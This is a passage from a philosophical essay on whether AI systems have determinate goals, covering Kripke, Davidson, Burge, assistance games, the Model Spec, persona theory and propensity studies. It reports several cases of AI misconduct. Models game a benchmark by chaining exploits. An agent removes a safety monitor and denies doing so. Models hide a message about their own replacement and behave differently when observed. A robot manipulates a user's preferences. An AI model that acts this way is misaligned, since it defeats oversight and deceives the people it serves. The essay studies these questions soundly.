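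Barman and colleagues also consider Kripke's appeal to shared practice. Other people hold a speaker to a rule by continuing to correct her, while a model in a test is compared only with a fixed record of past judgements. Barman and colleagues add that a practice can determine which answers are correct without identifying the capacity that produces them. The same is true of goals, since a community's decision about what a system should do would not explain what it does.

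### Eligible goals

David Lewis gave a reply to Kripke that may work better for goals than for meanings. He held that some properties are objectively more natural than others, and that when two interpretations fit equally well, the correct one assigns the more natural properties. Adding is going on in the same way when the numbers get big, while quadding is doing something different. Lewis called quadding "worse by a disjunction", which makes it a less eligible thing to intend.

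Boghossian doubts that one notion of naturalness could cover both physical properties and mathematical functions. That doubt matters less for cheese and soap, which are both physical. Another objection is that people know what they mean without working it out, and others normally take their word for it, which would be puzzling if meaning depended on facts about naturalness. This objection need not apply to a mouse or a language model, since we don't have to assume that either has this kind of authority about its goals.

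Lewis also remarked that nothing in the person amounts to an intention to do different things in different cases. We can check this in a network. A mouse that was going to switch from cheese to soap in 2041 would need some way of registering the date, and engineers could look for it. But eligibility does not help with the cases that worry developers, because cheese and yellow things are both fairly natural goals, and so are helping a user and winning the user's approval. In those cases we have to rely on the system's behaviour and internals.

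### The community's own rule

A sceptic who can question what one person means can also question what a million people mean. Together they have still done only finitely many sums, so some function like quus fits all of them. The difficulty also affects the sceptical solution, which relies on a rule for when people may say "Jones means addition". The sceptic can produce a rival to this rule too, and someone who denies that there are any facts about meaning cannot explain why one rule is in force rather than the other.

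This objection applies fully to goals. If all the overseers agree that the mouse wants cheese, the sceptic can ask whether they mean cheese or queese. The overseers can settle the mouse's goal only if something has already settled what they mean. If nothing has, then human goals are as indeterminate as the mouse's, and there is no special problem about AI.

### The lifelong solitary

A person who had been alone since birth could apparently follow rules. He might cut a notch in a tree each morning, notice one day that he had missed one, and add it. Kripke says we can describe a Robinson Crusoe as following rules, but that when we do, we take him into our community and apply our criteria to him.

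This concedes a great deal, because Crusoe need never meet us. He only has to behave in a way that would pass our tests. The community's role is then much like that of Davidson's ideal interpreter, who need not exist.

The objection is even stronger for goals than for rules. A young octopus never knows its parents and lives mostly alone, but it still hunts crabs and tries another approach if the first one fails. We may doubt that it follows rules, but it is much harder to deny that it is trying to catch the crab.

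### Triangulation

Donald Davidson argued that thought is social. When a bell rings and a dog salivates, the dog is responding to the bell, but also to the vibrations in the air and to the stimulation of its own nerves. Davidson held that we say its response is about the bell because we respond to the bell too, and we find the dog's responses similar to one another because they go with bells. A line from the dog to what it is responding to and a line from us to what we are responding to would cross at the bell. He called this triangulation. Without a second creature, he thought, nothing would determine which cause in the chain a thought is about.

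The second part of his argument is about error. To have a belief, he held, a creature must grasp that the belief could be false. It can get this idea only by finding that another creature's response differs from its own in a situation they share, and for full thought the two must also communicate. In Verheggen's version, a person can have language or thoughts only if they have used language with someone else about things around them both. The two do not need to share a set of rules, so two people are enough and a community in Kripke's sense is unnecessary.

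The mouse might be trying to reach the cheese, to receive light of a certain colour, or to produce a certain pattern in its network. If a second mouse approaches the same cheese from the other side, the two receive different patterns of light but have the cheese in common.

However, a second sense or a second position could single out the cheese just as a second mouse could. If a mouse can both see and smell the cheese, the causal chains ending in its eyes and nose both lead back to the cheese. As the mouse moves, the pattern in its eyes changes, but it keeps heading for the same spot. Davidson could reply that we might still describe the mouse as responding to a long list of patterns, one for each position and sense, rather than to the cheese. But we could also make such a list for two mice, with one pattern for each. If the list is an unnatural description of two mice, it is equally unnatural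 for one.

A second sense can reveal errors as well. A stick in water looks bent but feels straight, so a creature that trusted its touch could correct its first impression. Davidson would say that correcting a response is different from having the idea that one was wrong, and that only communication provides that idea. He may be right about belief, but a creature can pursue an end without the idea of error, since it can turn back from a dead end without thinking "I was mistaken". Triangulation therefore gives little reason to think that goals in the minimal sense require other agents. Triangulation matters more if having a goal requires full belief, as Davidson thought real desire did.

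### Goals in borrowed words

Burge's patient, who fears that he has arthritis in his thigh, depends on other people in another way. He has had arthritis for years, and most of what he believes about it is true. When his doctor tells him that it affects only the joints, he accepts this and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh. His fear was false, but his duplicate's fear is true because the duplicate's community also uses the word "arthritis" for the ailment in his thigh.

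A goal expressed in the same words would differ in the same way. If the patient wants to be rid of his arthritis, healthy joints are enough to fulfill that goal in our community, but in the other community the pain in his thigh has to go too.

Applying this to AI requires two identical language models in communities that use a word differently. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, describe a suitable case, although they use it for another purpose. They imagine a language with the same syntax as English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistical patterns as ours, a model trained on them would plausibly have exactly the same weights. If users in each community then typed "find a treatment for my arthritis", the two copies could, on Burge's view, have different objectives, and the dependence on other speakers would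 be constitutive.

Someone who thinks objectives are intrinsic can appeal to narrow content again and say that each copy is looking for a treatment for whatever people around it call "arthritis". Other speakers then determine which disease that is, much as the layout of the maze determines where the cheese is. Burge would object that the patient is worried about a disease, not a word, which seems right. But the description the copies share also predicts how each would respond if a user explained the term.

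Burge's argument is also limited to goals that a system takes from people's words. It does not apply to the maze agents or the CoinRun agent, which never learned any words.

### Whether a language model can defer

The patient's thought is about arthritis, despite his mistake, because he defers to others about what the word means. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models cannot defer in this way. They think words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". What she said seems false because she meant the animal, even though everyone else assumes she meant the cricket bat. Borrowing a word also requires an intention. Kripke held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same person as the speaker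 he heard it from. Someone who likes the sound of "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor.

These intentions need not be conscious, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that models lack even unconscious ones. The software that prepares text for a model cuts the text into pieces that often do not match units of meaning, and it gives "bat" the same numerical code whether the word means the animal or a cricket bat. Training then teaches the model which pieces are likely to follow which. If the model has any beliefs, they are about these patterns, and if it has any intention, it is to predict the next piece. Users engage in a kind of pretence when they treat its output as meaningful, and this is often a good way to learn something true.

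Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, are more optimistic. They imagine Luke, who first learns of the mathematician Peano from a sentence that wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, even though he knows nothing true that distinguishes Peano from Gödel. Luke's use of the name refers to Peano because other people's use of it leads back to Peano. A model trained on the same sentence receives a name with the same history, whereas ants that happened to trace the sentence in sand would not be referring to anyone. Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have proved that models' words refer, but they find none of the obvious objections convincing.

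One objection is that history alone doesn't settle what a word refers to. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, points out that the history of the word "water" leads back to oxygen as well as to H₂O, since every sample contains oxygen, so something else must explain why the word refers to water. This is again Davidson's problem of choosing among causes. Cappelen and Dever suggest that a name refers to the dominant source of the information a system associates with it, whatever the system intends. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a model has one code for "Muhammad", so if the dominant source is a famous boxer, a model that tells some other Muhammad his credit score will be talking about the boxer. Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, answer Mandelkern and Linzen from an internalist position, the view that meaning lies within the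 speaker.

The argument about codes is weaker than it looks. "Bat" enters the network with one code, but later layers combine it with the surrounding words, so it produces different activations in a sentence about caves than in one about cricket. The same holds for two people called Muhammad. Actions can also resolve an ambiguity. If a user asks a shopping agent for a bat for Saturday's match and it orders one made of willow, we know which kind it was looking for. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the agent still represents only relations between pieces of text. But they define an implicit intention as a connection from inner representations to behaviour, and a shopping agent has many connections of roughly that kind. The dispute is then about what its inner states represent, which the token example does not settle.

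If deference requires an intention to use a word as other people do, it cannot be the source of all of a system's goals. That intention is itself a goal, and if it also got its content by deference, it would require a further intention, and so on. A system that gets goals by deference must therefore have at least one goal that it got some other way. If deference requires no intention, it is easy, but then a system's words could refer to arthritis even if the system was not pursuing anything.

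Nunes and Antunes (2024), in *Machines of Meaning*, also assume that a machine already has goals when it learns what words mean. On their account, the machine learns what a symbol refers to by interacting with a community of users, which may include other machines, and by experiencing situations in which the symbol is relevant. The community helps give the machine's words their meaning, and the machine's goals guide what counts as relevant.

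### Systems outside the practice

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, draws the most sweeping conclusion about AI from these ideas, that language models have no goals. Wittgenstein used the term "language game" for a shared activity in which words count as moves that others can accept or correct. Fenoglio argues that when a person uses a language model, only the person is playing, however capable the model is. Only people judge whether an output is correct, bear responsibility for acting on it, and determine its standing by accepting or rejecting it. On this view, misalignment is a mismatch between a model's outputs and what people expect, and alignment is a matter of engineering constraints within human institutions. Reward hacking is still a real problem, just as metal fatigue is a real problem in an aircraft, which has no goals either.

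Fenoglio relies on Kripke for the claim that no fact about an isolated system determines what counts as following a rule correctly. He accepts that no behaviour could show that a system had joined the practice of giving reasons, because joining depends on its position among others who can challenge and sanction it. This account is reasonable for responsibility but less convincing for goals, since a bear can be trying to get honey without having any standing in such a practice.

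Fenoglio's own example suggests the same. In an incident that came to light in July 2026, models in a test chained together unforeseen exploits to do well on a benchmark. Fenoglio says that the system adopted no goal of its own but optimised the goal it had been given by a route nobody had specified. Metal fatigue, by contrast, does not optimise anything. When people ask about an AI system's objective, they usually mean whatever makes this difference, and it does not depend on whether anyone holds the system responsible. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems a standing that they now lack.

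One can also take Wittgenstein's approach without denying that AI systems have goals. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) explains that his warnings about how people describe these models concern the use and misuse of words, and that he does not hold a reductionist view of the models. He distinguishes a language model in the strict sense, which only computes probabilities for the next piece of text, from the chatbot or other system that contains it. The model does nothing until someone builds it into such a system. It may therefore make sense to ask what a coding agent is trying to do, but not what the language model inside it is trying to do.

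Wittgenstein's remarks also suggest a practical approach to alignment that needs no theory of machine goals. An instruction does not determine how it should be applied. If a host asks a guest to clear the table, the guest does not throw the plates away, because they have had similar training and share a culture. A robot might throw them away, and a list of exceptions would always leave something out. Writing the instruction in a formal language narrows the gap, but programmers can still differ about what they expect a program to do. On this approach, developers should train systems on many examples of how people carry out instructions in ordinary settings, drawn from more than one culture. A community would then shape a system's behavior much as it shapes a child's. But its influence would be causal, like that of the people who design training mazes.

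## Objectives that refer to an overseer

Some objectives refer to another agent. A robot whose objective is to do what Nora wants must know something about Nora to achieve it, whereas a mouse can find cheese without knowing anything about its trainers. Developers find such objectives appealing because they cannot list in advance everything that a capable system should do.

### Pointing and copying

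Suppose a kitchen robot trains in Nora's house, where she asks for coffee every morning. Its objective may come to point to her wishes, so that it aims for Nora to have whatever she wants, or it may copy the wish she had during training, so that it aims for her to have coffee. Both objectives lead to the same behaviour while she wants coffee. If her doctor then advises her to give up coffee and she asks for tea, a robot with the first objective makes tea, while a robot with the second makes coffee and may treat her request as an obstacle.

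*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues against having a robot infer a person's reward function from her behaviour and adopt it as its own. If she wanted coffee, the robot would then want coffee for itself, and "we don't want the robot to want coffee". The paper instead gives the robot the fixed objective of maximising the person's reward, which it pursues better as it learns what she wants.

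If an overseer's wishes never change during training, the training cannot distinguish an objective that refers to those wishes from one that copies their content. Similarly, mazes that contain only yellow cheese cannot distinguish an agent that seeks cheese from one that seeks yellow things. It would help if the robot also served Ben, who drinks tea, but it might still learn "coffee for Nora, tea for Ben", which copies two wishes. The overseers would have to change their minds during training, often enough to affect what the robot learns.

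### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the pointing objective as a game between a human and a robot, now often called an assistance game. At the start, chance picks the state of the world and a number or list of numbers, θ, that describes what the human wants. She sees θ. The robot does not, although both know how likely each value was. At every step both of them act, each sees what the other did, and both receive the same reward,

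R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

which depends on the state, the two actions and θ. The robot does well only if she does, so it has a reason to learn what she wants and she has a reason to teach it.

In one example, a human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. Suppose every value of θ is equally likely and hers is 0.49. If she were working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, since one of each is worth only 1. But the robot would then infer that she prefers staples and make 90, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot infers that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own work but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

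Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as they would alone, so its inferences would be wrong when someone is trying to teach. The better outcome requires both players to interpret "one of each" the same way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate the best pair of policies as if the players could agree on them before the human learns θ, and leave choosing between equally good pairs to later work.

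*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives fast algorithms that let the human and the assistant each learn a policy over repeated interactions. In the long run, they get at least about 63 per cent of the reward that the best pair of policies would have got. Under a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly, no fast algorithm can guarantee a larger share.

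### When the robot should ask

Suppose the robot assigns a 70 per cent probability to Nora wanting coffee and 30 per cent to her wanting tea. The right drink gives a reward of 10 and the wrong one gives 0. Asking her reduces the reward by 1, because it interrupts her. If the robot makes coffee without asking, the expected reward is 0.7 × 10 = 7. If it asks and she answers correctly, the reward is 10 − 1 = 9, so it should ask.

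If the chance of coffee is 95 per cent, making coffee is worth 9.5 and asking is still worth 9, so the robot should get on with it. In general, it should ask when

(chance of being wrong) × (loss from being wrong) > cost of asking.

A small chance of a serious mistake can therefore justify asking a question. If there is a 1 per cent chance of deleting files that Nora wants to keep, and losing them would be 1,000 times as bad for her as being asked, then the expected harm of not asking is 10 times the harm of asking.

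Whether the robot should ask also depends on how accurate Nora's answers are. If the chance that she wants coffee is again 70 per cent, but she is half asleep and names the drink she wants only 60 per cent of the time, coffee is still more likely even when she says "tea", by 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 to 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The robot would make coffee whatever she said, so asking would waste her time. If she names the right drink 90 per cent of the time, asking is worth 9 − 1 = 8, and the robot should ask.

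### A change of mind

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game so that θ never changes. A robot that relies on this assumption can have an objective that refers to Nora's wishes and still behave as if it had copied them. Suppose it starts out thinking she is equally likely to want coffee or tea, and assumes that she asks for the right one nine times out of ten. Each request for coffee then multiplies the odds of coffee by nine. After 30 mornings of coffee, she would have to ask for tea 30 times before the robot considered the two equally likely again. Until then, it would treat every request for tea as a mistake. If the robot allowed for a 1 per cent chance each morning that her taste had changed, two requests for tea would make tea more likely than coffee.

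Letting θ change raises the harder problem of which of Nora's wishes should count. If the reward depends on what she wants at the time, the robot could increase it by persuading her to like whatever is easiest to make. If it depends on her wishes at the start, the objective has become a copy of those wishes. A compromise would be to count only changes of mind that the robot did not cause, but then a robot that reminded her of her doctor's advice would have to ignore any change of mind that resulted.

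### The pointer and its target

Suppose one copy of the robot is in Nora's kitchen and an exact duplicate is in Ben's. Before either person speaks, the robots have the same weights and activations, and both have the determinate objective of bringing the person they serve whatever that person wants. But coffee would satisfy the first robot's objective and tea would satisfy the second's, because Nora and Ben want different drinks and not because of any difference inside the robots.

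The target therefore depends constitutively on another agent, because a fact about Nora is part of what makes coffee the right drink. But this dependence comes from the content of this particular objective, not from what it takes to have an objective. If a robot sought cheese, its target would not depend on another agent in this way. As with narrow content, someone who thinks objectives are intrinsic can say that the duplicates share one objective, though different drinks satisfy it.

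In the formal game, even the target is settled before anyone moves, because chance has already fixed θ, though the robot lacks evidence about it. A real person may not have made up her mind. If Nora has not, there is no fact about which drink the robot should bring until her answer settles it.

In defining the game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the robot has the pointing objective, but training may not produce it. The reward for the CoinRun agent was correct, and the agent still learned to run to the right. A network trained to serve Nora might likewise learn to seek her approval, or just to make coffee. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues are therefore too optimistic about trained networks when they write that misalignment in AI comes entirely from the robot's lack of information, and that if we could describe the correct reward function, we could program it in.

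### Gaps in the instructions

Most instructions leave far more open than a choice between two drinks. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell compare an AI system's reward function to an incomplete contract. A complete contract would specify what an employee should do in every possible situation and give her a reason to do it. According to *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025), legal scholars have long recognised that nobody can write one.

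Hadfield, in *Incomplete Contracts AI Alignment*, gives the example of a robot whose designers reward it for carrying boxes across a room. They cannot foresee everything that might be in its path, so if something fragile is in the way, the robot loses no reward by knocking it over. A person doing the same job would walk round it, even though her contract does not mention it. Hadfield explains the person's behaviour with Adam Smith's idea that people imagine how an impartial spectator would judge what they are about to do.

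Contracts work despite their gaps because they are part of a larger social structure. Hadfield (2018), in *AI Alignment and Incomplete Contracting*, points out that the law and the norms of a working relationship supply implied terms. For example, if a delivery contract gives no date, a court may require delivery within a reasonable time, even if neither party thought about it. What the contract requires therefore depends partly on courts and customs.

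The comparison works well for what a system ought to do but, like a designer's intention, it is a poor guide to what the system's objective is. Norms can become part of a robot's objective only if the robot has learned them or has learned to consult them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose research on how to build systems that connect incomplete instructions to the surrounding norms as people do.

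*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* describes one approach that relies on outside rules, such as the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, and another, constitutional AI, in which a model uses written principles to criticise and rewrite its own answers. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) suggests training models in the methods lawyers use to interpret ambiguous rules, and testing whether the models apply those methods to their own instructions. The difference between pointing to norms and copying them matters here because norms also change. A system that had copied the norms of its training data would gradually fall behind the community it served.

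Hadfield also asks whether a system's willingness to seek human input could be a sign of alignment. On its own it would be a weak sign, because a robot that knew Nora well would rarely need to ask, while one with other aims might ask often to gain her trust.

### OpenAI's 2026 Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI argues that models now need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes OpenAI as calling faithfulness to human intent "the foundation of this approach".

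The objective in OpenAI's Model Spec refers to more than one party and has limits. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. A chain of command determines whose instructions prevail in a conflict. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, and that it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. OpenAI says that training them to obey only the instructions it considered good for society would mean judging moral questions on a very broad scale.

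The new text also deals with the gap between what people ask for and what they would want on reflection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage saying that literal obedience fails people in cases they did not foresee, but that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines their agency. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that she could regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of her decision as a decision she has already made. By this standard, a robot that had served Nora 30 coffees could ask whether she was sure when she asked for tea, but if she said yes it should make tea, however likely it thought she was to prefer coffee. The Spec therefore refers to what people decide as well as to what they want.

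Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers that several considerations already favour, so they do not teach a model what to do in hard cases. This also matters for the model's objective, because such examples may not distinguish concern for the user from a desire for approval.

The Spec is evidence of what OpenAI wants, but only indirect evidence of what its models pursue. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and warns that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that a week before OpenAI updated the Spec, it reported that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

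Testers could look for an objective that refers to an overseer by changing what the overseer wants and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes to match. The results would need careful interpretation. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) warn in *Singapore Consensus* that simple details of experimental design can greatly alter the results of such evaluations of a system's values. Models may also behave differently when they think someone is observing them, so any test of what they pursue may show only how they act under observation.

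### Whether the overseer has a preference to point to

An objective that refers to an overseer's preferences is only as definite as those preferences. People's stated preferences depend partly on how they are asked, as *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) showed in a series of experiments. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The subjects learned a game in which a vehicle loses 1 point for every move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching a goal. They then compared pairs of short paths.

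People can sensibly compare two paths in at least two ways, by the scores so far or by the quality of the decisions. Suppose the vehicle starts four moves from the goal. Path A goes three moves away from it and collects two coins, for a score of −1. Path B goes three moves towards it and collects none, for a score of −3. Path A has the better score so far, but the best possible final total after path A is 42, compared with 46 after path B, so path B shows the better decisions. If people compare scores, the usual model of noisy choice predicts that they will pick A 88 per cent of the time. If they compare decisions, it predicts that they will pick B 98 per cent of the time. An algorithm designed on the assumption that people compare scores would treat a choice of B as evidence that they dislike coins.

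Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to move people towards one standard or the other by displaying the relevant number beside each path, training people to calculate it, or changing only the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The others were "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Shift towards comparing scores | Shift towards comparing decisions |
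|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the number | 39 (scores), 43 (decisions), 42 (control) | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Trained people, same game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Trained people, then switched to a new game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Changed the question | 9 | Small (p < 0.05) | Small, not significant |

Here p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the change had no effect. The researchers suspect that people who had learned the harder calculation were too tired to apply it in a new game. In a version of the game with random tunnels, neither of two reworded questions significantly moved people towards the standard it was meant to favour, and one significantly moved them towards a different standard. The groups were small, so the effects of wording in particular are uncertain.

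Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they changed how people express their reward function without changing the function itself. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, they changed the planner but not the reward. That is a fair description of this game, because the researchers had taught everyone the point values. For the same reason, the experiments cannot show whether people's values are equally settled outside the game, such as when they judge which of two poems is better and have no list of points to consult. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite research in which raters sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach a system the norms they thought it should have. They conclude that ratings are more like survey answers than observations of stable preferences.

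Suppose Nora has never considered what to drink instead of coffee, and would say yes if the robot offered either tea or juice. If she would be equally happy with both, either choice is right. But she might come to prefer whichever the robot offered first. In that case, no fact about her before the offer makes tea or juice the right choice, and by making the offer the robot helps create the preference it is supposed to serve.

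The robot's designers could make the target more definite by specifying it as the answer Nora would give to a neutral question if she knew the relevant facts. Somebody would have to decide which questions are neutral and which facts are relevant, so the target would depend on that person as well as on Nora. She might also answer differently on different days. The robot would definitely be trying to give her what she wanted, but whether it offered tea or juice first would depend on something else, such as a habit left over from training.

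## How users and other AI systems change what a model pursues

Other agents can affect what a system pursues even if its objective does not refer to any of them. Rajcic and Søgaard use an example of two mice to illustrate different ways this can happen. The mice look for the same cheese, and each can see which way the other goes. In the cooperative version, both mice benefit when either finds the cheese. In the competitive version, each tries to get there first.

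Suppose mouse *a* heads straight for the cheese when it is alone but turns away when mouse *b* is around. It may want the cheese as much as ever and be trying to mislead *b*, in which case it has a fixed objective that it pursues differently in company. It may instead want cheese when it is alone and safety when another mouse is near, which would be a conditional objective. Or meeting *b* may have ended its interest in cheese, which would be a changed objective.

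An experimenter could tell these apart. If she puts *b* behind glass, where it cannot reach the cheese, a mouse that understands this has no reason to bluff and will go to the cheese. A mouse that wants safety in company will still turn away. If she then takes *b* out of the grid, the mouse with the conditional objective will seek cheese again, but the mouse with the changed objective will not.

Rajcic and Søgaard object that the usual measures of goal-directedness assume that other agents' decisions don't affect an agent's utility. The objection is fair when two agents, *a* and *b*, compete to reach a piece of cheese first, because the value of *a*'s move then depends on where *b* goes. But *a* can have this goal whatever *b* does, and *b*'s move affects only whether *a* achieves it.

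### Conditions and changes

Someone who believes that objectives are fixed can always redescribe a changed objective as a conditional one. Let c be 1 when *b* is present and 0 when it is absent. A mouse that wants safety in company then maximises

R = (1 − c) × R_cheese + c × R_safety,

which is a single reward function that never changes. If the mouse still ignores the cheese after *b* has gone, we can let c be 1 from the moment the mice first meet, and the formula fits again. Because this method works for any behaviour, its success tells us nothing about the mouse. MacDermott and colleagues' measure had a similar problem when the utility function could reward exactly what a system does.

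A conditional description of the mouse's objective is useful only if it predicts something new. If the mouse also seeks safety around a third mouse and a fourth, the experimenter can expect the same with a fifth. But if she has to add a clause for each new companion, she is only recording what happened. If the mouse keeps seeking safety after *b* leaves, that counts against a conditional objective, because the condition can no longer be simply that *b* is near and has to refer to the past.

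The mouse's reaction to the prospect of meeting *b* is also evidence of what it is pursuing. If it wants cheese and foresees that meeting *b* would end its interest in cheese, it has a reason to avoid *b*. A mouse that maximises R has no such reason, and might even seek *b* out if safety is easier to get than cheese, just as a robot might persuade Nora to like whichever drink is easiest to make.

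It is harder to test whether a language model's objective persists after other agents leave. The maze agents kept preferences from earlier goals because training had changed their weights. A language model's weights usually stay the same while people use it, so users and other AI systems affect it through the text it receives. When another agent stops sending messages, its earlier ones remain in the conversation and can still influence the next reply. An experimenter who wants to remove that agent's influence therefore has to remove its messages too.

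Whether an objective has changed also depends on what we take to have it. A model with fixed weights responds to text in the same overall way throughout, so we can always describe it as having one objective that is conditional on the text it receives. A single conversation isn't fixed in this way, and it may be more natural to say that its objective changed halfway through. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, warn that we cannot reliably match each goal to one model, one running copy or one conversation. A cluster of copies may share a goal, or its members may have competing goals.

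### The character and the network

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that an AI assistant's goals belong mainly to a character. On their account, a language model first learns to predict text, which requires it to represent what the people in the text want. For example, to continue a story in which Linda asks David for a reference without knowing that he is after the same job, the model has to take David's ambition into account. Later training refines the model's picture of one character, the Assistant, whose traits then largely explain how the finished system behaves. They think it may be wrong to attribute goals to the network, but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as we do to David.

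Training a model to write insecure code can lead it to express a wish to harm people, even though the training examples contain nothing about harming anyone. This does not happen if the users in those examples explicitly ask for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain both results with their theory that training makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would have written the examples. Someone who plants security flaws unasked is probably malicious, but writing flawed code on request is only doing what the user asked.

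The theory also explains why a model can easily state a goal it has never shown any sign of pursuing. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, a sentence about not revealing its secret goal, and left the goal for the model to fill in. The model wrote "making paperclips" and then gave an ordinary, helpful answer. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training rewarded this goal. The model more likely borrowed it from stories about AI.

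Marks and colleagues leave open whether the network also has goals of its own. On the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, it has alien aims and plays the Assistant only to further them, so it might one day stop. On the "operating system" view, the network has no aims and runs the character as a computer runs a simulation. The "router" view falls between these. If developers trained a model to keep users engaged, for example, it might develop a simple mechanism that switched characters until it found one the user liked. The whole system would then be directed at engagement, even if none of its characters was. Other possibilities are that another character is playing the Assistant, or that the network is following a story in which the Assistant starts out helpful and becomes corrupt without having planned to.

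A model may behave differently with different users. If the shoggoth view is right, it may be putting on different performances in pursuit of one objective. If the operating system view is right, the users may be talking to different characters with different goals, and the model has no objective beyond the characters' goals.

The evidence is mixed on the shoggoth view, which holds that the underlying network has aims of its own. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it treated them as part of a programming file and wrote the rest of the file. This counts against the view, since a network with strong aims of its own would presumably pursue them outside conversations too. In another test, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 finish a user's message that promised it one task if a coin landed heads and another if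 it landed tails. When heads meant calculating a probability with dice, which the model had preferred in earlier tests, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water, it continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Over 50 versions of the test, it systematically favoured the coin result that led to its preferred task, while the same model before its training as an assistant typically gave each result about 50 per cent.

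The Assistant's preferences affected words that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing. This might be because the network itself has an aim, or because training on the Assistant's replies also changed how the network writes other text. Marks and colleagues do not think such observations do much to settle the dispute.

### Drift during a conversation

If goals belong to characters, a user who changes the character a model plays may change the goals. Anthropic, which develops Claude, describes experiments that tracked changes of character inside three openly available models. Researchers asked the models to play 275 characters, such as an editor, a jester and a ghost, and recorded their activations. They took the average difference between the activations for the Assistant and those for the other characters, and called this direction the Assistant Axis. Characters such as consultants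 and analysts lie near one end of it, and ghosts and hermits lie near the other.

The researchers simulated thousands of conversations and tracked the models' positions on the axis. The models stayed near the Assistant's end in conversations about coding, but drifted away from it when users disclosed emotional distress or pressed them to reflect on their own nature. One simulated user told the model Qwen 3 32B that it was awakening to consciousness. As the activations drifted, the model went from replying cautiously to encouraging the user's delusions. When the researchers reran the conversation while keeping the activations within their normal range, the model stayed cautious, which shows that the drift was one cause of the bad replies.

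The drift looks more like a response to conditions than a lasting change. According to *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a model's position depends most on the user's latest message rather than on its previous position. This is only moderate evidence, because the latest message depends on the conversation before it. Models can also drift without a human user. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites earlier research in which LLaMA-2-70B moved significantly away from its assigned personality within eight rounds of talking to itself.

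These experiments measured activations and replies, so they don't show whether the model's goals changed. A model that starts to talk like a ghost may have acquired a ghost's aims, or it may still be trying to please a user who enjoys ghosts.

### Which features of a situation matter

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) measured behavior on a much larger scale in *Propensity Inference*. They put 23 language models in 11 simulated situations that offered a chance to do something people would disapprove of. In one, an AI system that sorted a chief executive's messages could hide a message recommending that the company discontinue the system. They varied 12 features of the situations independently and collected 628,653 samples.

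They estimated how much each feature changed the odds of misconduct. An effect of 2:1 doubles the odds, which raises a rate of 1 per cent to about 2 per cent, or 33 per cent to 50 per cent. Six features were strategic, meaning they should matter to a system that chooses actions as means to an end. These included whether the model had a stated goal, whether its values conflicted with those of the people around it, whether it faced replacement, and whether misconduct would achieve anything. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant material, and instructions to act independently or consult people.

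The strategic and non-strategic features explained the models' conduct about equally well. The largest effects came from stating a goal, from conflicts between the AI's values and people's, from instructions not to act against people's wishes, and from instructions about independence. More capable models tended to be more sensitive to conflicts, but they were not necessarily defending their own values. In one situation, the user wanted an email sent urgently, and some recent Claude models asked for clarification instead of sending it. Järviniemi and colleagues scored this as misconduct, though a conflict may be a good reason to check with the user.

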